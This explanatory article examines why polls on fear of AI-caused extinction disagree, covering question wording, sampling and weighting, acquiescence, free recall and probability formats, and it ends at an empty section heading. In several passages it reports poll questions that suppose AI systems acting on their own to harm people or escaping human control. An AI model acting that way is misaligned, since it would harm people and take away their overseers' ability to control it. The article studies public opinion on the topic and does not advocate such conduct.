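# Why public concern about AI risk is hard to measure: estimating how many people fear AI doom

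## What the polls report and which groups they count

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and comparably severe loss of human control over the future. AI doom is an informal name for such an outcome, and a person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to it. Several heads of AI companies have publicly warned of the risk, and pollsters now ask the wider population about it. They are trying to measure prevalence, the share of a population that holds a view or belongs to a group. The number of people who fear an outcome is not evidence of how likely it is.

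Recent American estimates range from 27% to 73%. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found that 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a poll of adults by the research firm Public First for the news outlet Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity; the fullest account is The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In October 2025, 53% of adults surveyed by Yahoo/YouGov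 (2025) said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The lowest figure comes from The Argument, an American online magazine. Its director of political data, Jain (2026), reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters think extinction by AI is likely.

| Poll | Result | Outcome in question (question text for Yahoo/YouGov, published summary for the others) | Dates | Who answered, and how |
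|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) | "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | Released 30 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults; Quinnipiac usually polls by telephone |
| Politico/Public First, via The Express Tribune | 63% see at least a moderate risk (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) | Advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online |
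| CBS News | Most worry | AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Published 18 September 2026 | US public |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 53% likely (20% very, 34% somewhat, before rounding) | "AI will destroy humanity", as a prediction that will come true "at some point in the future" | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online |
| The Argument, via Jain | 27% likely | Humanity would go extinct because of AI | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters |

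### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Each of these percentages is an estimate. Public First questioned 2,064 adults in the United States and inferred the views of the rest from their answers. This works well when the sample resembles the wider adult population, which it rarely does without some correction.

Pollsters usually correct a sample by weighting it, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known population figures. Suppose university graduates make up 38% of a population but 50% of a sample. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.76 of a person (38 divided by 50) and each non-graduate as 1.24 (62 divided by 50). If 40% of the graduates and 60% of the non-graduates are worried about AI, the raw result is 50% and the weighted result is 52.4%. CBS News (2026) weighted a May 2026 survey by gender, age, race, education and vote in the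 2024 presidential election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, included region in its weighting but not past vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that official statistics don't record. If people who join survey panels worry more about technology than other people of the same age and education, the estimate will still be too high after weighting.

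The margin of error is the range of chance variation from sampling alone, and pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of respondents who give an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is used because 95% of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its average. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which produces the widest margin. In Politico's poll n is 2,064, so p(1 − p)/n is 0.25/2,064, or about 0.000121. The square root is 0.0110, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0216, or 2.2 percentage points, the margin the Express Tribune reported. If Public First drew many random samples of this size and asked each the same question, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.2 points of the result of a complete count.

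The formula does not account for people who refuse to answer or for how respondents understand the question. It also assumes a random sample and equal weights. The CBS News survey of May 2026 also had 2,064 respondents, but its published margin was 2.7 points. Such a gap normally arises because only one pollster has allowed for the design effect (the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate). For a telephone poll of 1,316 adults in May 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gave a margin of 3.4 points with the design effect included, while the formula alone gives 2.7. With the same allowance, the September sample of 1,202 would have a margin of about 3.6 points.

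Margins of error are larger for subgroups than for the whole sample. The May survey by CBS News/YouGov (2026) had a weighted count of 415 respondents under 30, and the formula gives a margin of 4.8 points for a group of that size, before any design effect. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and both figures have larger margins than the 63% for the whole sample.

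Sampling error is far too small to explain the spread in the table. The 73% and 27% results differ by 46 points. For two independent polls, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ), or 3.0 points for samples of 1,202 and 3,008. Doubling the variance of both polls, a generous allowance for weighting, raises it to 4.2 points. Chance would produce a 46-point gap as often as one time in twenty only if each poll had questioned about nine people. The ten-point gap between the Quinnipiac and Politico results is also too large for sampling error to explain. Both polls covered US adults in the same month, and the margin on their difference is 3.3 points, or 4.6 with doubled variance.

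The Argument polled registered voters and the others polled adults or the public at large, but this difference cannot fully explain the gap between its 27% and the 73% figure. Even if a third of adults were unregistered and, implausibly, every one of them thought extinction likely, the share among all adults would be two thirds of 27% plus one third of 100%, or 51%, which is still well short of 73%.

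The results differ mostly because the pollsters asked different questions and so counted different people. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the September polls followed public warnings about rogue AI agents and some people may have changed their minds over the summer. But a steady rise in concern can't explain why the figure was 53% in October 2025 and 27% in June 2026.

### Whom a figure might describe

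A single poll question can produce several figures for how many people see a danger. In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents called it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Another 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none, according to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its other figures for this question match The Express Tribune's. The remaining 15% gave no answer. An editor could accurately report that 17%, 37%, 63% or 78% of Americans see a danger, depending on the lowest level of risk they include.

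Editors also change what a poll's figure is said to measure. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) used "fear" for respondents who saw at least a moderate risk, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used the stronger "terrified" for the same poll. Respondents who call a risk moderate are judging its size. They may be frightened or resigned, or they may not have thought about it before being asked.

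A percentage about AI doom could describe any of these groups:

- people who have heard of the risk, whatever they make of it;
- people who think it possible, such as the 78% in Politico's poll who saw at least a small risk;
- people who say they are concerned when a pollster asks, such as the 73% in Quinnipiac's;
- people who think it likely, such as the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov survey or the 27% in The Argument's;
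- people who raise it unprompted, before anyone has named AI as a threat;
- people who rank it among the issues that matter most to them;
- people who act on it, for instance by giving money, joining a protest or changing career;
- people who identify with a community organised around the risk.

The list runs roughly from the loosest test to the strictest, but each group need not sit wholly inside the one above it, so the size of one group doesn't necessarily put a ceiling on the next. Most people who insure a house against fire think a fire is unlikely but are concerned about it because the loss would be so great, and the same reasoning applies more strongly to extinction. Sputnik mentions two Anthropic employees who, in the week of Politico's poll, put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Someone who shared that estimate, and expected little danger after those ten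 years, would be "very concerned" in Quinnipiac's terms. The same person ought to answer "not very likely" to Yahoo/YouGov's question, and so join the 47% who called the destruction of humanity unlikely.

People can also think an outcome likely without being much troubled by it, perhaps because they expect it centuries from now or think nothing can be done. Others rank AI as a top issue for reasons unrelated to extinction. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, but only about 2% both did so and thought extinction likely. People's actions don't reliably show what they believe either, since someone with a p(doom) of 5% may give up a career to work on the problem while someone with a p(doom) of 50% does nothing.

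Published totals are enough to show some of these overlaps. If A% of a sample give one answer and B% give another, at least (A + B − 100)% must have given both. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, but only 47% of the same sample said its effect on humanity as a whole would be "mostly negative". The other 53% expected a mostly positive effect or an even mixture, or were not sure. So at least about 6% of the sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

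Other answers on the same list are just as hard to reconcile. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans cannot control it. At least 24% must have said both. Sixty per cent thought AI likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% thought both that and the destruction of humanity likely. Some of these respondents may have been careless, but many may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "this could well happen", which a person can say of several rival predictions without contradiction. The question also had no "not sure" option, which probably pushed undecided people towards the middle answers. If so, some of the 53% think AI doom is only possible, and the 20% who chose "very likely" are a safer count of those who expect it.

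Concern and enthusiasm also overlap. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. At least 15% were therefore both, so a count of concerned people is not a count of opponents.

### Which outcome people fear

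The polls in the table also name different outcomes. The Argument asked about extinction, which is the narrowest outcome because it leaves no survivors. Politico and Yahoo/YouGov used the phrase "destroy humanity", which will suggest extinction to most people but could also suggest the collapse of civilisation. Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to human survival, and such a threat may never be realised. CBS News asked about AI models harming people, which could mean injuring one person, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many people fear extinction.

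The definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and severe loss of control, even if everyone survives. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 63% of respondents thought it likely that humans will become unable to control AI, ten points more than the share who thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity. But the 63% is not a clean measure of belief in existential risk either, because the question did not specify whether the loss of control would be permanent or how severe it would be.

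The share of people who report concern can be much lower when a poll question doesn't mention AI. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, and 45% were not. That 41% is 32 points below Quinnipiac's result, even though AI is a technology and anyone afraid of it had reason to say yes. But YouGov also asked about something that *will* cause the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about something that *could potentially threaten* survival, so the missing mention of AI may account for only part of the difference.

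The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried respondents more, and 52% chose human beings using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans worry much more about people misusing AI than about AI itself. Because only 33% of the sample chose autonomous agents, at least 40 percentage points of the 73% concerned about human survival must be people who feared human misuse more or did not choose between the two.

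Those 40 points still belong in the count. A person who fears misuse more may also fear autonomous AI a great deal, and misuse could cause extinction, for example if someone used AI to design a pandemic pathogen. But many advocates and researchers who speak of AI doom mean a system that escapes human control, and only a minority of Quinnipiac's respondents put that danger first.

None of the published wordings in the table sets a time limit. Yahoo/YouGov asked about "some point in the future", and The Express Tribune describes the Politico question as one about AI eventually destroying humanity. A respondent who expects disaster in ten years and one who expects it in a thousand can truthfully give the same answer.

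### What "AI doomer" means

Journalists and critics often call people who fear AI doom "AI doomers". The term is usually unfriendly, and people disagree about whom it covers. In its broadest sense, a doomer is anyone who thinks extinction by AI is plausible enough to deserve attention and some sacrifice to prevent. This includes many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies, who signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a narrower sense, a doomer thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth trying to prevent, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. The word can also mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable and resistance is pointless. Writers on climate change often use "doomer" this way, but few people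 think this about AI.

Some writers also use the word more loosely, for people who expect AI to put artists out of work or for anyone gloomy about technology in general. The second use fits badly, since many people who worry about extinction by AI are optimistic about most other inventions.

Each meaning of "doomer" would produce a different count from the same poll. In Politico's poll, 78% saw at least a small risk of AI destroying humanity, but the broadest meaning also requires a willingness to give something up. According to Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% preferred to run the risk for the sake of American leadership. If that answer is the test of sacrifice, at most 43% were doomers in the broadest sense. At most 17% were fatalists, since that is the share who thought the destruction of humanity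 almost certain, and the true figure is probably far lower because a person can hold that view and still want governments to act.

The word also mixes a belief about risk with a preference about policy. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, and 31% wanted it to continue. Among Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% backed a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, but 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

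Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, has proposed replacing "doomer" with labels based on p(doom). The labels refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Bensinger would call people with a p(doom) below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists", those between about 2% and 20% "AGI-wary", those between 20% and 80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". Separate terms would describe what people want done about AGI. The labels have not caught on, and they don't fit the polls in the table because answers such as "somewhat concerned" and "moderate risk" do not correspond to fixed probabilities.

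## Wording the question

Small changes to a question about AI doom can move the result by more than the margin of error. The effect of any one change is hard to measure by comparing polls, because polls that word a question differently usually also differ in date, respondents and earlier questions. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review covering mainly North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) concluded that survey results on AI depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. A split-sample experiment isolates the effect of framing by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question, so that a difference larger than sampling error can be attributed to the wording.

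YouGov ran such an experiment in April 2023, soon after technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. It gave each of 1,000 respondents one of three versions of a question. The first asked only about a pause, and 57% supported it. The second cited the letter and its fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% were in favour. The third also quoted critics of the letter, and support was 60%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but with about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 7.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of five points.

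Earlier that month YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the second version, and 69% supported a pause. The same wording produced results eight points apart in the two polls, twice the widest gap between the three wordings. The letter was more recent news during the earlier poll, and respondents in the later poll answered a question about human extinction before the one about a pause.

Regulation is a similar case. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated support at 70% from a very similar question, which they put to 2,444 US adults that April for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Two polls can thus differ by 15 points with hardly any change of wording.

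### Concern, worry and likelihood

When YouGov asked the same people about both concern and likelihood in April 2023, the figures were almost equal: 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely to. For some other threats, likelihood came out higher: 62% thought an act of God likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one. Comparing separate polls makes questions about concern seem to produce higher figures than questions about likelihood: the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll were concerned, while the 27% reported by Jain thought extinction likely.

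The order of the questions may have narrowed the gap for AI. Respondents judged the likelihood of extinction just before the question about concern, and some may have wanted their answers to be consistent. YouGov also skipped the question about concern for the 10% who had called extinction by AI impossible. Even so, the evidence that the word "concerned" inflates the figure is weak, because it rests on comparing polls that also named different outcomes.

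Elsey and Moss pointed out that the word "concerned" is ambiguous, since a respondent who chooses it might mean that extinction by AI is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought of it makes them anxious. To measure anxiety separately, they asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

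The remaining 28% worried at least a fair amount, 18 points below the 46% who had told YouGov they were concerned about extinction. The two surveys were only days apart, so a change in the news probably doesn't explain the gap. Elsey and Moss asked about a much broader subject, the negative effects of AI, which include lost jobs and fake videos. That should have raised their figure. The most likely reason it was lower is that people can judge something concerning without often thinking about it.

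This too is a comparison between polls, and their answer scales differed. People who worried "a little" fell on the low side of one scale, while people who were "somewhat concerned" fell on the high side of the other. The survey also did not include a question about daily worry over other issues, such as climate change or crime, so its results can't show whether 28% is low for a public issue. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were especially likely to worry, and that expectation was more closely tied to worry than a belief in extinction was. Some of the 28% were probably thinking about work or privacy.

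### How far ahead the question looks

More people rate extinction as likely when the question covers a longer period. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of US adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In the YouGov poll, which asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

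An event must be at least as likely within 50 years as within 10, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 50. The size of the time period's effect on answers is fairly well supported, because each survey asked the same respondents about both periods. But people who see both periods side by side may feel they should give different answers. A pollster could check this by asking half of a sample about one period and half about the other.

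YouGov's question had no time limit, and its figure for AI was 44%, twice Elsey and Moss's 50-year estimate of 22% from the same month. The missing time limit probably explains part of the difference, but the answer options may also contribute. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could tell Elsey and Moss that extinction was "slightly likely" and not be counted in the 22%.

The time horizon also changes which groups look most fearful. Among adults under 30, 30% told YouGov that humanity was likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The difference was smaller at longer horizons.

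### What the question names

Far more people are concerned about ordinary harms than about extinction. In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 Americans about the effects of technology, and 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 76% about government surveillance and 41% about the end of the human race. These figures come from one sample and one scale, so they are good evidence of a real difference in opinion. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy over ten years, 58% on jobs and 39% on the country as a whole.

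Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, suggest that extinction draws a weaker response because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. They were looking for messages that mobilise people, though, and someone can believe in a risk without acting on an advertisement about it. Still, a pollster who asks about "harm" or "serious risks" will count many people who are worried about something other than existential risk.

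How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. Monmouth described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 41% of respondents expected more harm than good from it, against 9% who expected more good. Two or three months later, Elsey and Moss estimated that 31% expected more harm and 48% more good. They thought Monmouth's phrase might make respondents think of hostile machines, but their own poll also offered more answer options, and comparing the two polls cannot separate the effects of these differences.

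Naming a particular threat tends to raise the share of people who say they are concerned about human extinction, even though anyone concerned that AI will end the human race has reason to be concerned about extinction in general. In April 2023, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, 46% about AI causing it and 66% about nuclear weapons causing it. YouGov compared this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than a broader one that includes it. A named threat is easier to picture than extinction in the abstract. The 23-point gap for nuclear weapons is too large to be chance, though the three-point gap for AI could be. However, the general question came first, and some respondents may have become more concerned as the survey went on.

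YouGov's early 2026 question about "a technology" ending the human race fits the same pattern. Its wording was almost the same as that of YouGov's 2023 question about AI, but its result, 41%, was five points lower. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published later in 2026, put concern about AI at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives. On the technology question, it had been 46% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans. Liberals and Democrats are not identical groups, and events between the two surveys may explain part of the rise. A pollster could measure how much the name "AI" adds by asking half of one sample about AI and the other half about technology.

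### Undecided respondents

A "don't know" option lowers the percentage for every other answer, and many people may choose it on questions about AI. Eileen Yam, who works on science and society surveys at the Pew Research Center, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the share answering "not sure" reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions. The share varied much more in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026. Only 1% were unsure whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, but 30% were unsure how AI would affect American competition with China, and 33% were unsure whether federal or state government should lead on regulation.

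Questions about extinction also leave many people undecided. In April 2023, 16% of YouGov's respondents were unsure whether humanity would end within a decade, and 19% were unsure about the next millennium. If the Yahoo/YouGov question of October 2025 had offered a "not sure" option and 16% had chosen it, the result would have been between 37% and the published 53%, depending on which answers those people would otherwise have given. No randomised test of adding that option to this question narrows the range.

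When asked about competition with China, 40% of people who had not used AI in the past month chose "unsure", compared with 27% of frequent users. If a poll forces an answer, its guesses will therefore come disproportionately from people with little experience of AI.

Offering a middle answer has a similar effect. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. In a recent Pew survey, 37% took the middle position between concern and excitement, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, although the percentages varied a good deal with the wording.

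### The tendency to agree

Some respondents agree with whatever statement the pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. They may do this because of temperament, out of politeness to the interviewer, or because agreeing is easy when they have no opinion. Acquiescence matters most when few people hold the belief in question. If 5% of a population hold a belief and one in ten of the others agree with it by default, the poll will show 14.5% agreement, and about two thirds of those counted will be false positives.

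Political scientists have measured acquiescence with split-sample experiments on rumours and conspiracy theories in the United States and China. They gave some respondents an original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others its opposite. Without acquiescence, the share who accept the original should equal the share who reject the opposite. The original version produced the higher estimate of belief on all but one of 53 questions. In the most striking American case, 64% agreed that the FBI's director had alerted Congress to new emails connected with Hillary Clinton in October 2016, but only 22% of those given the opposite statement rejected it.

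A pair of opposite questions also allows a correction. If T is the true share of believers and acquiescence adds *a* points to whichever statement people see, then:

original version = T + a

opposite version = T − a

The average of the two results is T, and half the difference between them is *a*. In the example, T is 43% and *a* is 21 points. The method assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both directions.

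The size of the effect depends on who answers. Among the American respondents in the original experiments, the average gap between the two versions was about 15 points on questions about the 2016 election. Other researchers repeated the work in August 2025 and found a gap of 12 points on the same online platform and 5 points on a panel with more careful respondents. They also randomly varied whether people could answer "not sure". On the more careful panel, the gap was largest when that option was available, so adding it does not eliminate the effect.

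These randomised experiments are strong evidence that acquiescence exists, but they were not about AI. A question such as "How concerned are you?" contains no statement to agree with, so it is probably less exposed. Yahoo/YouGov's format, in which respondents judged whether each of a series of predictions was likely to come true, is more exposed. Acquiescence may help to explain why majorities in that survey thought it likely both that AI will become too intelligent to control (63%) and that it will never surpass human intelligence (61%). If the two predictions were exact opposites, subtracting 12 points of acquiescence from each figure would make them total 100% and leave 51% holding the first belief. They are not exact opposites, so 12 points is only a rough indication. A safer question gives both sides, for instance by asking whether AI is more likely to cause human extinction or not to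 cause it.

### Rating threats and choosing between them

Pollsters who mention other threats can ask respondents to rate each one or to choose between them, and the two methods give very different results. Respondents who rate each threat can rate several highly, so adding threats need not lower concern about AI. YouGov asked about AI alone in its first poll of April 2023 and about AI and eight other threats in its second, and 46% were concerned about AI in both. YouGov also changed several other things between the polls, including the questions that came earlier in the survey, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. In the second poll, AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

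The figure for AI falls sharply when respondents have to choose among threats. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 16% picked "robots / artificial intelligence". Nuclear war came first with 55%. Elsey and Moss allowed only one choice from a short list in 2023, and an estimated 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In that same month, 44% told YouGov that extinction by AI was likely. These results are consistent because a person can think AI is dangerous and nuclear war is more dangerous.

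Competition from other issues on a list can change which party looks more worried about AI. In the August 2025 list question, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI, but Democrats were more concerned in the technology question six months later. Climate change may explain the reversal, because 56% of Democrats picked it, compared with 12% of Republicans, and those who did had one fewer choice left for AI. The six-point gap on AI could be due to chance once weighting is taken into account, but Elsey and Moss also found that Republicans were more likely to choose AI, at 6% compared with 3% of Democrats.

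### A fixed list or free recall

A survey question that lists threats reminds respondents of ones they might not have thought of. The alternative is free recall, in which respondents write down their own answers unprompted.

Rethink Priorities (2024) used free recall in a survey of about 1,500 adults in Great Britain between 31 July and 2 August 2024. It recruited them through Prolific, an online pool of paid study participants, and kept 1,452 after quality checks. Respondents had to list the three things they thought most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The researchers drew up 20 categories based on a pilot study, earlier research and the answers themselves. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, assigned each answer to a category, rated the fit and separately checked each assignment. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. "Robots" counted as AI,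 but "technology" alone went into a different category. The researchers weighted the sample by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

An estimated 9% of British adults named AI. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Climate change came first with 58%, then nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and cosmic events such as asteroids with 25%. Natural disasters, at 10%, were roughly level with AI. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities urged caution about this result and suggested that these voters had more room to name a less obvious threat because they seldom named climate change.

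The 9% is the share of people who thought of AI when naming three leading threats. It leaves out anyone who takes the risk seriously but thought first of war, climate change and disease. It also includes people who think extinction from any cause is nearly impossible but filled in the blanks because the survey required it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, had already used the method on smaller samples. Its *Paper summary* (2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI before they saw any material about it. The Observatory has since repeated the question with 300 Americans at a time. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives 12% for April 2023, 15% for April 2024 and 24% for December 2025,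 and its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) gives the latest figure, 34%.

| Format | Survey | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each threat | YouGov, US, April 2023 | 46% concerned; 44% think it likely |
| Choose up to three from a list | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 17% |
| Choose up to three from a list | YouGov, US, August 2025 | 16% |
| Choose one from a list | Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | 4% |
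| Name three, unprompted | Rethink Priorities, Britain, July–August 2024 | 9% |
| Name three, unprompted | Existential Risk Observatory, first surveys | 7% (US), 11% (Netherlands) |
| Name three, unprompted | Existential Risk Observatory, US, 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" of the risk and everyone else "unaware". Readers objected that someone may know the argument and still rank three other threats higher. The Observatory doubted that this mattered much, because it thought few people have three other serious worries about extinction. But the great majority of British respondents named three threats, and anyone who ranked AI fourth would have counted as unaware. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants don't take the questions seriously. It also says that the 34% means little on its own. For a random sample of 300, that figure would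 have a margin of error of more than five points.

Rethink Priorities compared its 9% with the 17% who had chosen AI from YouGov's list in Britain a year earlier, and offered two explanations for the gap. The first is prompting, where people don't think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. If so, the 17% includes people who formed the view while answering, and the 9% is the better count of those who already had it. The second is self-censorship, where people do think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly, unless they see it on a list and take it to be an acceptable answer. In that case, the 9% is too low.

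In the Observatory's first surveys, participants listed the likely causes of extinction before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI risk. On average, 40% of them mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher in the second list, so a reminder can easily change people's answers. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

To check for self-censorship, Elsey and Moss asked Americans to estimate what share of the population would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. People may report an embarrassing opinion more freely when they can attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held the view themselves. The gap may mean that some respondents concealed their view, but it may equally mean that people overestimated how many others held it. Experiments on conspiracy theories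 in seven countries found that people do under-report stigmatized beliefs, though it is unclear how much stigma fear of AI carries.

People gave different numbers of answers in the two surveys, which complicates the comparison between 9% and 17%. Nearly all British respondents in the free-recall study gave three answers, while the percentages in YouGov's poll suggest that most people there chose two. More answers per person should raise every figure, and climate change was 20 points higher in free recall. AI was lower, so the number of answers cannot explain the gap and may have hidden part of it. The surveys' categories also differed. Nuclear weapons were lower in free recall too, at 42% against 55%, probably because many people wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. When they combined the two categories, the figure was 75%.

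American results point in the opposite direction. The Observatory's 24% in December 2025 came from free recall and was eight points higher than the 16% YouGov got with a list four months earlier. However, the Observatory recruited its respondents through Prolific and required three answers from each, while YouGov used its own panel. These differences may matter more than whether respondents saw a list, so the existing comparisons do not establish whether a list raises or lowers the figure for AI. A split-sample experiment could do so if it gave half the respondents a list and the other half blank spaces, and required exactly three answers from everyone.

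## Asking people for a probability of extinction

Pollsters can also ask for a probability, such as the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Numbers have advantages over answers like "somewhat concerned" because researchers can average them, compare them with specialists' forecasts and multiply them by the harm at stake. But most people have no number in mind until a pollster asks for one. They turn a vague impression into a figure on the spot, and small details of the question can change the figure they choose.

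People also give surprisingly high probabilities for risks they consider low. In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the forecasting researcher recalled a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%.

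Two polls suggest that people may call extinction by AI "not at all likely" even when they would give it a probability well above zero. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss estimated that 46% of US adults thought extinction by AI within 50 years was "not at all likely". That June, Rethink Priorities asked for the percentage chance by 2100, and the median answer was 15%. If the people who gave the lowest percentages would also have chosen "not at all likely", that phrase covered almost everything up to 15%. The comparison is rough because the polls had different respondents and time frames.

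### Percentages and "1 in X"

The clearest evidence of how much the format can matter comes from a public survey attached to a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought experts on threats to humanity together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also used Prolific to survey 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

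The graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and experts (6% and 3%).

The institute then went back to the same pool of graduates with a different question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X so that the risk was "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The ratios between the two sets of answers are:

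any cause: 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000

AI: 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a 1 in 30 million chance means an expected loss of about 270.

The graduates' other answers are hard to reconcile with either set of probabilities. Williams and the institute's staff reported that the graduates' median year of extinction was 2500 and their median number of future people was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion people would be born in about 70 years, some four centuries before 2500. If 2500 means an even chance of extinction by that year, with the same risk every year, the chance by 2100 would be about 11%. That is twice the graduates' percentage answer and more than a million times their "1 in X" answer. Medians for separate questions can come from different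 people, so any one graduate may not have held all these views.

### What could have caused the drop

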